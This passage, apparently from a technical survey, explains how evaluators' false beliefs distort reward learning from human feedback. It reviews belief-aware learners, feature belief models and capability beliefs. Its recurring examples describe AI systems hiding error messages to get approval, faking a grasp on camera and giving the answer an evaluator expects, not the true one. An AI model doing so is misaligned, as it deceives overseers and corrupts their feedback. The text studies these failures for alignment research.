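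The second CUDA setting is also ambiguous. Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck, and a calculation with their numbers supports this. The evaluator values the quiet log at −4.4. That value would be the same if stopping were worth −3 and a concealed failure −4.56, and some choice of rewards for the individual states would also reproduce all the evaluator's other judgements. But an open attempt, worth −2.5, would then be better than stopping. The feedback fits both sets of rewards equally well, so something else, such as the learner's initial values, must have led it to the right one. The theory therefore explains two of the successes.

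In all three successful settings, the evaluator underrates the policy that the belief-aware learner chose. Ordinary training already picks the policy that looks best to the evaluator, so a different policy will look worse. A developer who compared the two systems by asking the same evaluators would therefore prefer the wrong one. To see the benefit, the developer would have to show evaluators what really happened.

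### When the belief matrix is slightly wrong

No one could write down a real person's B exactly, so it matters how errors in B affect the result. Theorem 5.4 covers the case where the ambiguity is zero. Suppose that the learner uses a matrix that differs from the true one by at most ρ, and infers the return function G̃ that comes closest to explaining the feedback. If ρ is small enough, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

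The double bars denote the overall size of a return function, and Q is a number that depends on B. Halving the error in the matrix therefore halves the bound on the error in the returns. Lang and colleagues also use the bound to derive a limit on how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one.

Q can be large, though. In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that silence means success, but the learner assumes 85 per cent. The learner then infers that a silent success is worth 4.5/0.85, or 5.29, more than stopping, close to the true value of 5. Now suppose the evaluator is only 10 per cent sure and the learner assumes 5 per cent. The possibility of a silent success now adds only 0.5 to the value the evaluator expects from the quiet log, so the learner infers a value of 0.5/0.05, or 10. The belief model is off by five percentage points in both cases, but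 the second error doubles the estimate. An evaluator who hardly ever suspects something has happened provides little information about how much they would like it.

The theorem gives no guarantee when an ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to policies even worse than those ordinary training produces. A correct belief model therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement unless the learner also has a safe way to choose among the return functions that fit the feedback.

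### From whole histories to features

The belief matrix needs a column for every possible history. A task with ten steps and ten possible states at each step has up to ten billion histories, and a real computer or a long document has far more. People don't assign probabilities to complete histories anyway. Someone reviewing a program is more likely to think that it works, is simple and has no security holes.

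Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, meaning properties of the behaviour that the evaluator cares about. Their model has two main parts:

- **The ontology** gives the true strength of every feature in each possible course of behaviour.
- **The feature belief function** gives the strength of every feature that the evaluator believes to be present after each observation.

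The evaluator also has a weight for each feature, positive for features they like and negative for those they dislike. The true return of a course of behaviour is the sum of its real feature strengths, each multiplied by its weight. The evaluator's rating is the same sum calculated with the believed strengths. The learner isn't given the weights, but both sums use the same ones, so it can infer them from the ratings and the believed strengths, then apply them to the real strengths.

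The robot hand example needs only one feature, grasping. Suppose the evaluator believes the hovering hand has grasped the ball, a strength of 1, and rates the clip at 2. The learner infers that grasping has a weight of 2. The real strength of grasping in that clip is zero, so hovering gets a value of zero.

This version also covers an evaluator who reads a whole proof but misses its flaw. Correctness then has a real strength of 0 and a believed strength of 1. The earlier model of whole histories is the special case in which the features are the individual steps of the history.

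For simplicity, the theory assumes that features contribute independently to the return. It therefore cannot represent an evaluator who minds a security hole only in programs that handle passwords, unless that combination is listed as its own feature. The main results also assume that evaluators can give numerical ratings, and an appendix covers comparisons.

Some ambiguity may remain here too, because some changes to the weights may alter the return function without affecting any rating. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no such changes exist, so that the ratings determine the return function. Their Theorem 2.11 gives a sufficient condition for completeness, which is that the real feature strengths of every possible behaviour can be obtained by scaling and adding together lists of strengths that the evaluator has believed at some point.

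This condition means that if a harmful feature can occur, evaluators must sometimes believe it is present, though they don't have to be right every time.

### A vulnerability the evaluator missed

An example by Lang and Forré shows how a missing belief creates an ambiguity. An evaluator reviews four programs, and four features matter: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The first four columns of numbers below give the feature belief function as a matrix. To make the example concrete, suppose the evaluator's weights are −10 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 4 for validity. These weights produce the ratings in the last column.

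| Program | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Program 4 does contain a vulnerability, but the evaluator didn't notice it. Its real features are therefore 1, 0, 0, 1.

A belief-aware learner can find three of the weights. Program 4's rating gives validity a weight of 4. Subtracting this from the ratings of programs 1 and 2 gives −2 for a syntax error and 1 for simplicity, and program 3's rating is consistent with both. But the vulnerability column contains only zeros, so any weight for vulnerabilities fits the ratings. Lang and Forré point out that a learner could end up with a positive weight and reward the system for writing insecure code.

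An ordinary learner would wrongly assume that the evaluator saw the vulnerability in program 4. Validity already accounts for the whole rating of 4, so the learner would conclude that vulnerabilities have a weight of zero and do no harm. The belief-aware learner hasn't found the right weight either, but it can tell that the ratings contain no information about vulnerabilities.

Lang and Forré then add a fifth program, with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. Its believed features are 1, 0, 0, 1, and with the weights above its rating is −6. Subtracting 4 for validity leaves −10 for the vulnerability. This removes the ambiguity, so the learner can correct the evaluator's earlier mistake. Program 4 has the same real features as program 5, so it is also worth −6, although the evaluator rated it at 4.

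The fifth program would help an ordinary learner much less. The learner would have two programs with the same features but ratings of 4 and −6, and the best compromise would be a weight of −5 for vulnerabilities. If the evaluator missed nine vulnerabilities for every one they noticed, the estimate would shrink to −1. The belief-aware learner would still infer −10, because it accounts for the evaluator's belief that the nine highly rated programs were safe.

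To make this correction, the learner has to know that program 4 contains a vulnerability and that the evaluator missed it. The ratings don't provide either fact. If the evaluator had noticed the vulnerability and decided that it was harmless in that program, the learner would be overruling an informed judgement.

### Covering a belief model

In practice, nobody has a list of the features an evaluator thinks in, or a record of what they believed about each one. Lang and Forré therefore ask whether a different belief model could replace the evaluator's true one. They say that one model covers another if, for any weights in the second, the first has weights that give the same returns for all behaviours and the same ratings for all observations.

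By Theorem 3.2, the learner can use a complete covering model to infer the correct return function without knowing the true model. However, a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, so it may require more varied feedback.

Suppose an evaluator's model has one feature, security holes, with a weight of −10, while the learner's model has separate features for leaked passwords and unsafe handling of user input. The learner's model can represent the evaluator's by giving each feature a weight of −10. But the learner's model has two unknown weights, so determining them requires the evaluator to notice at least one example of each kind of hole, whereas one example of either kind would be enough in the evaluator's own model.

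Prior knowledge can reduce this burden. In Lang and Forré's example, based on the robot hand, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and has to press a button. The evaluator watches from below and can't see how high the hand or the button is. They think of the hand's position relative to the button, so rotating or reflecting the whole scene makes no difference to them. The learner's model instead lists all 16 combinations of hand and button positions separately.

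Suppose the learner knows that only pressing can earn a reward and assumes that rotated or reflected scenes have equal rewards. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity is then zero. Without the symmetry assumption, the learner could add 1 to the reward for pressing in one scene and subtract 1 in its upside-down mirror image. The two scenes look identical from below, so no feedback would rule this out.

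### A proposal to use foundation models

To obtain a covering model for realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and similar systems. As such a network reads a text, it produces a long list of internal numbers, which could serve as features. The proposal has four steps:

1. **Represent what the evaluator believed.** A network that imitates the evaluator's understanding reads what the evaluator saw, and the learner records its internal numbers.
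2. **Fit the weights.** The learner finds a weight for each internal number so that the weighted sums match the evaluator's ratings.
3. **Represent what really happened.** A highly capable network reads the complete behaviour, and the learner applies the same weights to its internal numbers.
4. **Train the policy.** The resulting scores serve as rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning.

No one has to translate the internal numbers into human concepts. It is enough, by Theorem 3.5, that a linear translation exists, meaning that each of the evaluator's features is a weighted sum of the internal numbers. The same translation has to work for both networks. Lang and Forré find this plausible because researchers have repeatedly found human concepts represented this way inside language models. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into interpretable features, rely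 on much the same idea.

The translation also requires the capable network to detect everything that the evaluator would care about if they understood it. For example, if correctness matters and the behaviour is an attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the network's internal numbers must reflect whether the proof is correct. Lang and Forré accept this requirement because their proposal is meant for future systems that are more capable than their evaluators. With a less capable network, the learner would have to deal with the network's errors as well as the evaluator's mistaken beliefs.

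The first step is the hardest, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative part of their proposal. The imitating network has to miss what the evaluator missed, and they suggest three ways to achieve this.

The simplest version applies when evaluators lack information but would understand it if they had it. The capable network can then play both roles. It receives only what the evaluator saw while the learner fits the weights to their ratings, and the complete behaviour afterwards. This is otherwise ordinary reward modelling. For the robot hand, the network would learn from the single camera's video and later score attempts using the full three-dimensional scene.

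When evaluators also lack understanding, hiding information from the network isn't enough. A developer could instead instruct the network to process the input as a typical human evaluator would, or train it further to do so. A language model can imitate a person's answers, but its internal activity may still reflect understanding the person lacks. Lang and Forré cite studies in which researchers could sometimes tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false. But they also cite a model trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments, whose internal activity helped predict human brain activity during the same task.

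If the imitation fails, the learner makes the same mistake as an ordinary learner. In the example of the missed vulnerability, the network's internal numbers would encode the vulnerability in program 4, and the learner would treat the high rating as evidence that the evaluator didn't mind it.

The third suggestion is to use an earlier version of the capable network, saved partway through training, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as a person. There is little reason to expect a close match, because an unfinished network may miss things that are obvious to people and notice things they overlook. Its internal numbers also may not represent the same things as the finished network's.

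Comparisons create a further difficulty because they determine ratings only up to a constant. This is harmless if the total strength of all features is the same for every observation and every behaviour. The internal numbers of a foundation model don't meet this condition, so the error in the inferred returns may differ from one behaviour to another. Lang and Forré leave it to experiments to show how much this matters.

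### What experiments would have to show

Theorem 5.4 has no counterpart for feature beliefs yet. Lang and Forré assume that the covering model is exactly right and leave a version that tolerates small errors to future work. Until someone proves one, it is unclear how closely an imitation of the evaluator would have to match the real person.

They suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs the researchers choose. In a small enough environment, researchers could calculate the ambiguity in advance and check whether the learner fails exactly where the theory predicts. They could also vary how much the evaluator sees and compare the results with those of ordinary training. To test the most doubtful assumption separately, researchers could apply a sparse autoencoder to the network that imitates the evaluator and check whether features that people overlook disappear from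 its internal activity.

No later study is known to have run these tests, though one may exist. The only known experiments with this kind of belief-aware learner are the four simulations from 2024, which gave the learner the evaluator's beliefs in advance, so estimating those beliefs from real people remains untested.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) is the closest later work, but it concerns the learner's beliefs. The learner can't see the true state of the environment and has to infer it using an imperfect model. Zolnouri and Cayci mention a user's beliefs and intentions as examples of what this hidden state might include, but they don't model how an evaluator's false beliefs affect their comparisons.

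Their main result separates the error in the learned reward into three parts. One comes from the limited number of comparisons, one from mistakes in the learner's model of the environment, and one from a mathematical adjustment that keeps the calculation stable when there is little data. More comparisons reduce the first part but not the second.

The result also requires the influence of past hidden states to fade quickly, because otherwise small errors can build up over time. For example, if any two hidden states share at least half of their observation probabilities, the condition holds only when they also share more than 60 per cent of their next-state probabilities. Many real tasks would not satisfy this, since a program with a vulnerability usually still has it at the next step. Zolnouri and Cayci tested their bounds only on synthetic data.

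## Mistaken beliefs about the environment and the system's abilities

An evaluator who sees and understands everything in a clip can still judge it badly if they are wrong about how the world works or what the system will do next. The previous section dealt with false beliefs about events the evaluator didn't see, while this one deals with false beliefs about what happens after the clip, such as whether a car will stay on a cliff road.

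### What happens after the clip

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an evaluator comparing two clips of a car. In one, the car drives straight to its destination along the edge of a cliff, and in the other it takes a longer route, well away from the edge. A perfect driver should take the cliff road because it is faster. But the evaluator's preference will train a car that may copy the cliff drive imperfectly, or copy it well and then swerve over the edge. An evaluator who wrongly expects perfect driving can therefore teach the car to take a road it can't drive safely.

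The formula that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 can't represent this concern, because it adds up only the rewards inside the clip. Knox and colleagues later proposed a regret model, in which people judge actions by how far they fall short of the best possible behaviour. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the two are equivalent if both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. They can differ on clips that stop early, because the regret model assumes the system will behave perfectly after the clip ends.

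Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect behaviour with whatever behaviour the evaluator expects. Let Q_b(s, a) be the return the evaluator expects if the system takes action a in situation s and then behaves as they think it will. Let V_b(s) be the return they expect if it behaves that way from s onwards. The believed advantage of an action is the difference between them:

A_b(s, a) = Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s)

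A clip's score is the sum of its actions' advantages, with later actions weighted less if the task uses discounting. The belief-based preference model is the Boltzmann choice model with these scores in place of the returns.

A small decision problem shows how much the belief matters. The system can take a safe action, which leads to a return of 0, or a risky one, which leads to a second choice where it either wins 10 or loses 10. The evaluator compares two clips that show only the first action, so neither clip contains a reward. If the evaluator thinks that the system will win with probability p, the risky action is worth

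10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

which is positive only if p is more than a half. An evaluator who expects the system to win 90 per cent of the time values the risk at 8 and prefers it. If the trained system wins only 30 per cent of the time, the risk is really worth −4. The opposite mistake is also costly. An evaluator who expects 30 per cent will choose safety, and if the system would have won 90 per cent of the time, this gives up a return of 8.

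The learner can also misinterpret the choice. If it uses the regret model, it assumes that the evaluator expected perfect play. When the cautious evaluator chooses the safe action, the learner therefore infers that even winning is worth less to the evaluator than the safe outcome, when in fact the evaluator doubted that the system would win. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) describes a related error, in which a learner treats every clip as the work of an optimal policy and can infer the opposite of the real preference.

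### A bound on the cost

Dandekar and colleagues measure an evaluator's mistake against an ideal belief. An ideal belief is one that leads the evaluator to label a fixed set of clip pairs in a way that produces the best policy that can be trained on those pairs. They use it as a theoretical reference point and don't propose calculating it in practice.

Let δ be the difference between the evaluator's Q-value and the ideal one for a single action in a single situation. Let γ be the discount factor, the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Theorem 4.3 states that

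return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ/(1 − γ)

If δ is 1 and γ is 0.9, the system can lose up to 1/0.1 = 10 from the mistake, ten times the original error. In this worst case, it repeats the bad action at every step, losing 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on. If the misjudged situation accounts for only 5 per cent of the system's discounted time, it loses at most 0.5, and it loses nothing if the error is too small to change which action looks best.

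For simplicity, the theorem assumes that each clip shows one action, the evaluator always chooses the clip with the higher score, and the trained policy obeys every preference. It also assumes that the policy stores a separate choice for each situation, so a mistake in one situation can't spread to others. Neural networks don't work this way, and Dandekar and colleagues leave that case to future work. They extend the bound to noisy preferences by adding a term.

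They also extend it to several misjudgements by using the largest δ. This seems to need another condition, because errors about two competing actions can add up. Suppose the better action is worth 5 and the worse one 3.5. An evaluator who underrates the first by 1 and overrates the second by 1 values them at 4 and 4.5, so the evaluator picks the worse action and loses 1.5, although neither error was larger than 1.

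The proof also assumes that the ideal belief exactly describes how the trained system will behave, and that the system always takes the action with the highest value under that belief. A system that meets both conditions already makes the best possible decisions. The theorem therefore seems to cover a car with slippery steering, if we count the slipping as part of the environment, but not a car that makes bad decisions later in the drive.

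### When to assume a perfect system

If evaluators could give unlimited error-free comparisons and the system could learn any policy, they should assume it will behave perfectly. Real systems have limited data, limited networks and sometimes unreliable motors, so the best policy they can learn may differ from the best policy in principle.

Dandekar and colleagues tested this in a simulated seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares. They limited the agent by making it act at random some of the time. A simulated evaluator compared clips from 100 random journeys, assuming a level of randomness that could be wrong. The table shows the agent's average return after training.

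| Randomness the evaluator assumed | Agent never random | Agent random 10% of the time | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

For the two clumsiest agents, the evaluator with the correct belief did best. The evaluator who assumed the agents were perfect taught them to walk close to the cliffs, and they often fell off. At 10 per cent randomness, however, assuming perfection worked better than the correct belief.

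The table supports the case against assuming perfection less strongly than the theory does. Assuming perfection lowered the return by only 0.37 with the 30 per cent agent and 1.09 with the 50 per cent agent, whereas assuming 50 per cent randomness in a perfect agent lowered it by 4.45. An evaluator who thought all four agents equally likely, and had to choose one assumption, would do best by assuming perfection, with an average return of −0.37 against −2.09 for the next best assumption. A belief closer to the truth did not always give better results, since assuming 10 per cent randomness gave the worst results with the two clumsiest agents. Evaluators should allow for a system's limits if they know them well, but acting on a vague suspicion that the system is clumsy could do more harm than good.

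### The priming study

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's preferences depend on what they think a system can do. They recruited 259 participants to compare clips from a driving simulator and told them that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video.

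Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, but one car in each pair drove faster and left less room for error. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks and balanced the groups, each group had 46 participants. They averaged each person's answers, using only those the person was extremely confident about.

People who had seen the crash chose the safer driving more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Ignoring ties, this means a randomly chosen person from the crash group would favour safety more than a randomly chosen person from the good-driving group about 66 per cent of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

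A crash video might also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. To check, the researchers asked participants which skills the car needed to learn, and GPT-4 rated the answers for safety concerns. The crash group's answers scored lower, which suggests that the video did change their opinion of the car. But people who have just watched a crash would probably mention it either way, so this doesn't fully separate the two explanations. The confidence filter is another weakness, because the videos could have affected which answers people felt sure about.

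The study shows that evaluators' opinions of a system can influence their preferences. No car was trained on those preferences, so the study doesn't show which group gave the more useful ones. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing evaluators representative clips of the current system between rounds of training, and warn that hiding its failures would be manipulation. Even representative clips could mislead evaluators early on, when the system is much worse than it will become. In the grid experiment, underestimating the agent was usually worse than overestimating it.

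### Fitting goals and expectations separately

A learner may not need to know exactly what an evaluator believes. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give a clip this score:

score = sum of r(s, a) over the clip + V(final situation)

Here r is the reward for what happens in the clip, and V is what the evaluator expects afterwards, perhaps wrongly. If nothing is random or discounted and both clips start in the same place, this gives the same preferences as the belief-based model. Unlike in that model, the learner fits r and V together from the comparisons, then trains the system on r alone.

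In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot has to reach a treasure on its right. The evaluator prefers a clip in which it steps left, because they wrongly believe the grid wraps around and the robot will reappear on the other side. A learner that uses the regret model and knows the real grid would infer that something on the left is rewarding. Marklund and Van Roy's learner can attribute the preference to V instead. It can separate r from V because r counts for every square the robot passes through, while V counts only for the square where the clip ends.

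They prove that the fitted r expresses the evaluator's real goals even if V is mistaken. The proof assumes that the evaluator's preferences between clips match their preferences between the futures they imagine, and that each clip's effect on those futures eventually fades.

They tested the method on two simulated evaluators who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. Only one believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same goal from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons, a lot for 25 squares, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster with pairs of clips that ended on the same square, because V then cancels out. Developers could try this with real evaluators, though it may be hard to find clips of complex behaviour that end in exactly the same situation.

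### Inferring beliefs from actions

The learner can sometimes work out what a person's mistaken belief is. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer how a person thinks the world works from what the person does. For example, a player who keeps crashing a spacecraft in a game presumably doesn't want to crash, so the method looks for a version of the game's physics in which the player's actions would have made sense.

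The method observes people's actions on tasks whose rewards it already knows. It assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = the sum over next situations s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × (R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

T is the probability the person assigns to each possible next situation, R is the known reward, and V is the value they expect from there on. The method adjusts T to make the observed actions as probable as possible. It assumes that T stays the same over time and that the person plans nearly perfectly given T. Correcting for the person's mistaken beliefs also requires knowing how the environment really works.

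One task isn't enough to identify T, a person's beliefs about what each action does. If someone is always trying to reach the same target, their behavior fits a belief that every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets, and sometimes assume that people only expect an action to have results that can really happen.

In one simulation, a user steered an object as if inertia didn't exist, and the method recovered exactly that belief. In another, a user confused the direction buttons on a grid. A standard algorithm couldn't use the user's moves to learn what they wanted when it assumed their beliefs were correct, but it succeeded when given the inferred beliefs. A variant that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than random but much worse than inferring the beliefs first and then the rewards.

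Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The players' actions would have made the most sense in a slower version of the game. The researchers used this result to build an assistant that worked out where the player was trying to go and chose the action that would get there in the actual game. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

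The assistant clearly helped, but that is only indirect evidence about people's beliefs. People may know how fast the game is but react too slowly, and a model in which they believe the game is slower would fit their actions then too. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may similarly plan with a simplified model even when they know the real physics. Their models of people's beliefs were also small, with at most seven adjustable parameters in the continuous tasks.

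The method needs actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a dataset of evaluations. An evaluator who plays a game before judging it, as the Atari contractors did in 2017, could provide those actions. A similar test would be hard to design for someone who judges legal advice.

### Inferring beliefs from ratings

In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) infer both goals and beliefs from ratings. They describe a robot vacuum cleaner that skips the living room because it would get stuck on the hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating. A learner that assumes the owner understands the robot might conclude that the owner wants the robot to get stuck.

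In their model, the evaluator imagines how the robot should behave, given what they want and what they think it can do. The rating depends on how closely the robot's actions match:

expected rating = maximum rating × (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

Each π is the probability that the imagined robot would take the action that the real one took. If the maximum rating is 5 and the evaluator gives each of the robot's three actions a probability of 0.9, the expected rating is 4.5. If a false belief lowers the third probability to 0.1, the rating falls to 2.2. The method searches for rewards and beliefs that explain all the ratings. It requires knowing how the robot really works, which features of a situation might matter to the evaluator, and how noisy the ratings are. It also requires initial assumptions about which rewards and beliefs are likely.

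Gong and Zhang simulated an evaluator who thought that the robot's up and down controls were reversed. The error in the inferred rewards was 12.2 with their method and 26.7 with a version that assumed the evaluator's beliefs were correct. That version learned roughly the opposite of what the evaluator wanted. These results show that the method can work when ratings follow its own formula.

They also ran a study in which a robot fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. Twelve valid participants rated a humanoid robot, and another 12 rated a wheeled one. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but participants expected it to spill more (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). Participants also cared more about keeping the humanoid dry (3.67 against 2.83).

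The method inferred both differences in the right direction from the ratings alone. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry. This is encouraging because the researchers could check the inferences against what people had said. But each person saw only seven demonstrations, too few to determine both their goals and their beliefs about every action. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same ratings, so the method's starting assumptions must have influenced the results.

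*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examined how much an error about someone's beliefs matters by simulating people who underestimated how often their movements would go wrong. The error in the inferred rewards depended less on the size of the false belief than on how much it changed their behaviour. A learner may therefore be able to ignore some false beliefs, but it has to model those that change what people do.

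Beliefs can also change while the learner is estimating them. Gong and Zhang kept their set of demonstrations short partly because people learn about a robot by watching it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models people whose estimates of an action's value change with experience. It covers people who learn by acting, so applying it to evaluators would require a model of what evaluators learn from each clip.

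## Separating ignorance from preference with outside evidence

An assistant fails to install a program, discards the error message and gives the evaluator a log that shows no errors, which she approves. She may not have known about the failure, or she may have known and not minded. If both explanations predict approval equally well, we can't tell which is true from her approval, however many similar approvals we collect.

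The learners in the last two sections mostly avoided this problem by assuming they knew something about the evaluator, such as what she believed or what she was trying to do. Even a learner that knew her beliefs exactly sometimes couldn't recover her values. Recovering them is much harder when the learner also has to infer her beliefs, with only her evaluations as evidence.

### Any values can explain any behaviour

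In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes everything that can go wrong in between, such as forgetfulness, poor planning and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function explain someone's behaviour, π, if p(R) = π. To make inferring R as easy as possible, they suppose that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

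Their Theorem 1 states that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. The proof is one line long, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. At least three extreme explanations therefore fit everyone:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
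- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.

An evaluation is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to the evaluator who approved the clean log. She may love clean logs, hate them and press the wrong button every time, or press "approve" out of habit. Watching her in more situations can't rule any of these out, since each explanation already accounts for what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a system does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the human's behaviour.

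Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these absurd ones, because they are among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The explanation "she wants to do exactly what she does" adds only a few lines of code to that description.

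Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few more lines of code. This is a more general version of the sign problem in estimating β. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one that expresses the true explanation in a single symbol.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, which would make a preference for simplicity harmful. Their main evidence is that human errors are so specific. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is wrong, the true explanation may be about as short as the absurd ones, but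 we still couldn't identify it by preferring simpler explanations.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a learner needs normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which it can't derive from observation. One example is the Boltzmann choice model, which assumes that people are more likely to choose options they value more. Evaluations can show that an assumption fits them badly, but if several assumptions fit well, evaluations can't show which is true.

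An example in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix suggests what other evidence might help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice we could find out which goal she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. They add that we already make many assumptions when we judge other people this way. One is that Alice wants the same thing in both games.

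### Learning to predict the evaluator

A developer might try to inform evaluators by having the system tell them what happened. But training the system to answer honestly would again depend on evaluators who can't always check the answers. Theorem 5.1 of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concerns this situation. The system answers a question about a hidden fact and earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 if it doesn't.

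Suppose a system is asked whether a piece of code works. From what the system can observe, there is a 90 per cent chance that the code has a subtle flaw, but an 80 per cent chance that the engineer who checks it will call it correct. The honest answer, "faulty", earns 0.2 on average, while "correct" earns 0.8. The paper calls this a learnable mistake because, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. By the theorem mentioned in the first section, every robustly capable system trained on such mistakes simulates the evaluation, so this one would answer "correct".

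Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, whether or not the code is faulty, the chance that they say "faulty" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so honesty is still the better strategy. A systematic weakness can also be harmless if it is small enough. An engineer who misses 40 per cent of flaws but never raises a false alarm will say "faulty" 54 per cent of the time. In this example, honesty stops being the better strategy only when the engineer misses more than 44 per cent of flaws.

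The theorem makes several demanding assumptions. The system must be robustly capable, meaning that it chooses the best policy however the circumstances change, which no real system does. Its answers must affect nothing except its reward, which excludes a system that could tamper with the evidence. The best policy must depend on the circumstances, and the system and its developers must divide the world into the same set of facts. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator reasons with a correct model of the world and errs only through lack of information, which the paper calls overly optimistic.

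*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) recounts that when Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on inaccurate labels, the models often became more accurate than the labels. The models apparently relied on what they had already learned instead of copying every error. This result is compatible with the theorem, since these models had not learned to predict their labellers perfectly. But if the theorem is a guide, this advantage should shrink as systems get better at predicting the people who judge them.

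Developers could avoid the theorem by removing the learnable mistakes from the reward. To do that, they need evidence from outside the original evaluation about what happened or what the evaluator would have said had they known.

### Anchor items

Anchor items are one source of such evidence. Suppose a developer prepares 100 logs from failed installations, 50 with the error message visible and 50 in which the assistant has discarded it. An evaluator rejects 47 of the logs with visible errors and approves 45 of those with hidden errors. She evidently minds failures she knows about, so she probably approved the 45 logs because she did not know the installations had failed.

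They could also mean that she dislikes reading error messages more than she dislikes failures, as the evaluator in the NumPy example disliked long logs. The developer could check by adding a short note to some of the clean logs to say that the installation failed. If she still approves those logs, failure doesn't bother her much.

Anchor items also let us estimate the guessing rate that the medical chatbot's learner needed. Suppose each anchor pairs a correct dose with a lethal one. Evaluators who can check doses get practically all of these pairs right, and the others guess. If evaluators are right on 70 per cent of the anchors, they must be guessing on about 60 per cent, because half of the guesses are correct.

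Estimating the rate of guessing precisely takes many anchors. With 100 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 42 to 78 per cent. At 42 per cent, the learner would infer a value gap of 1.24 for a correct dose, and at 78 per cent no gap would be large enough to fit the evaluations. About 2,100 pairs would narrow the interval to 56–64 per cent, but the inferred gap could still be anywhere from 1.85 to 2.83. The calculation also assumes that evaluators guess as often on anchors as on ordinary items. They may guess less often on anchors, because a lethal dose is easier to recognise than a slightly wrong one and evaluators who notice they are being tested will probably take more care.

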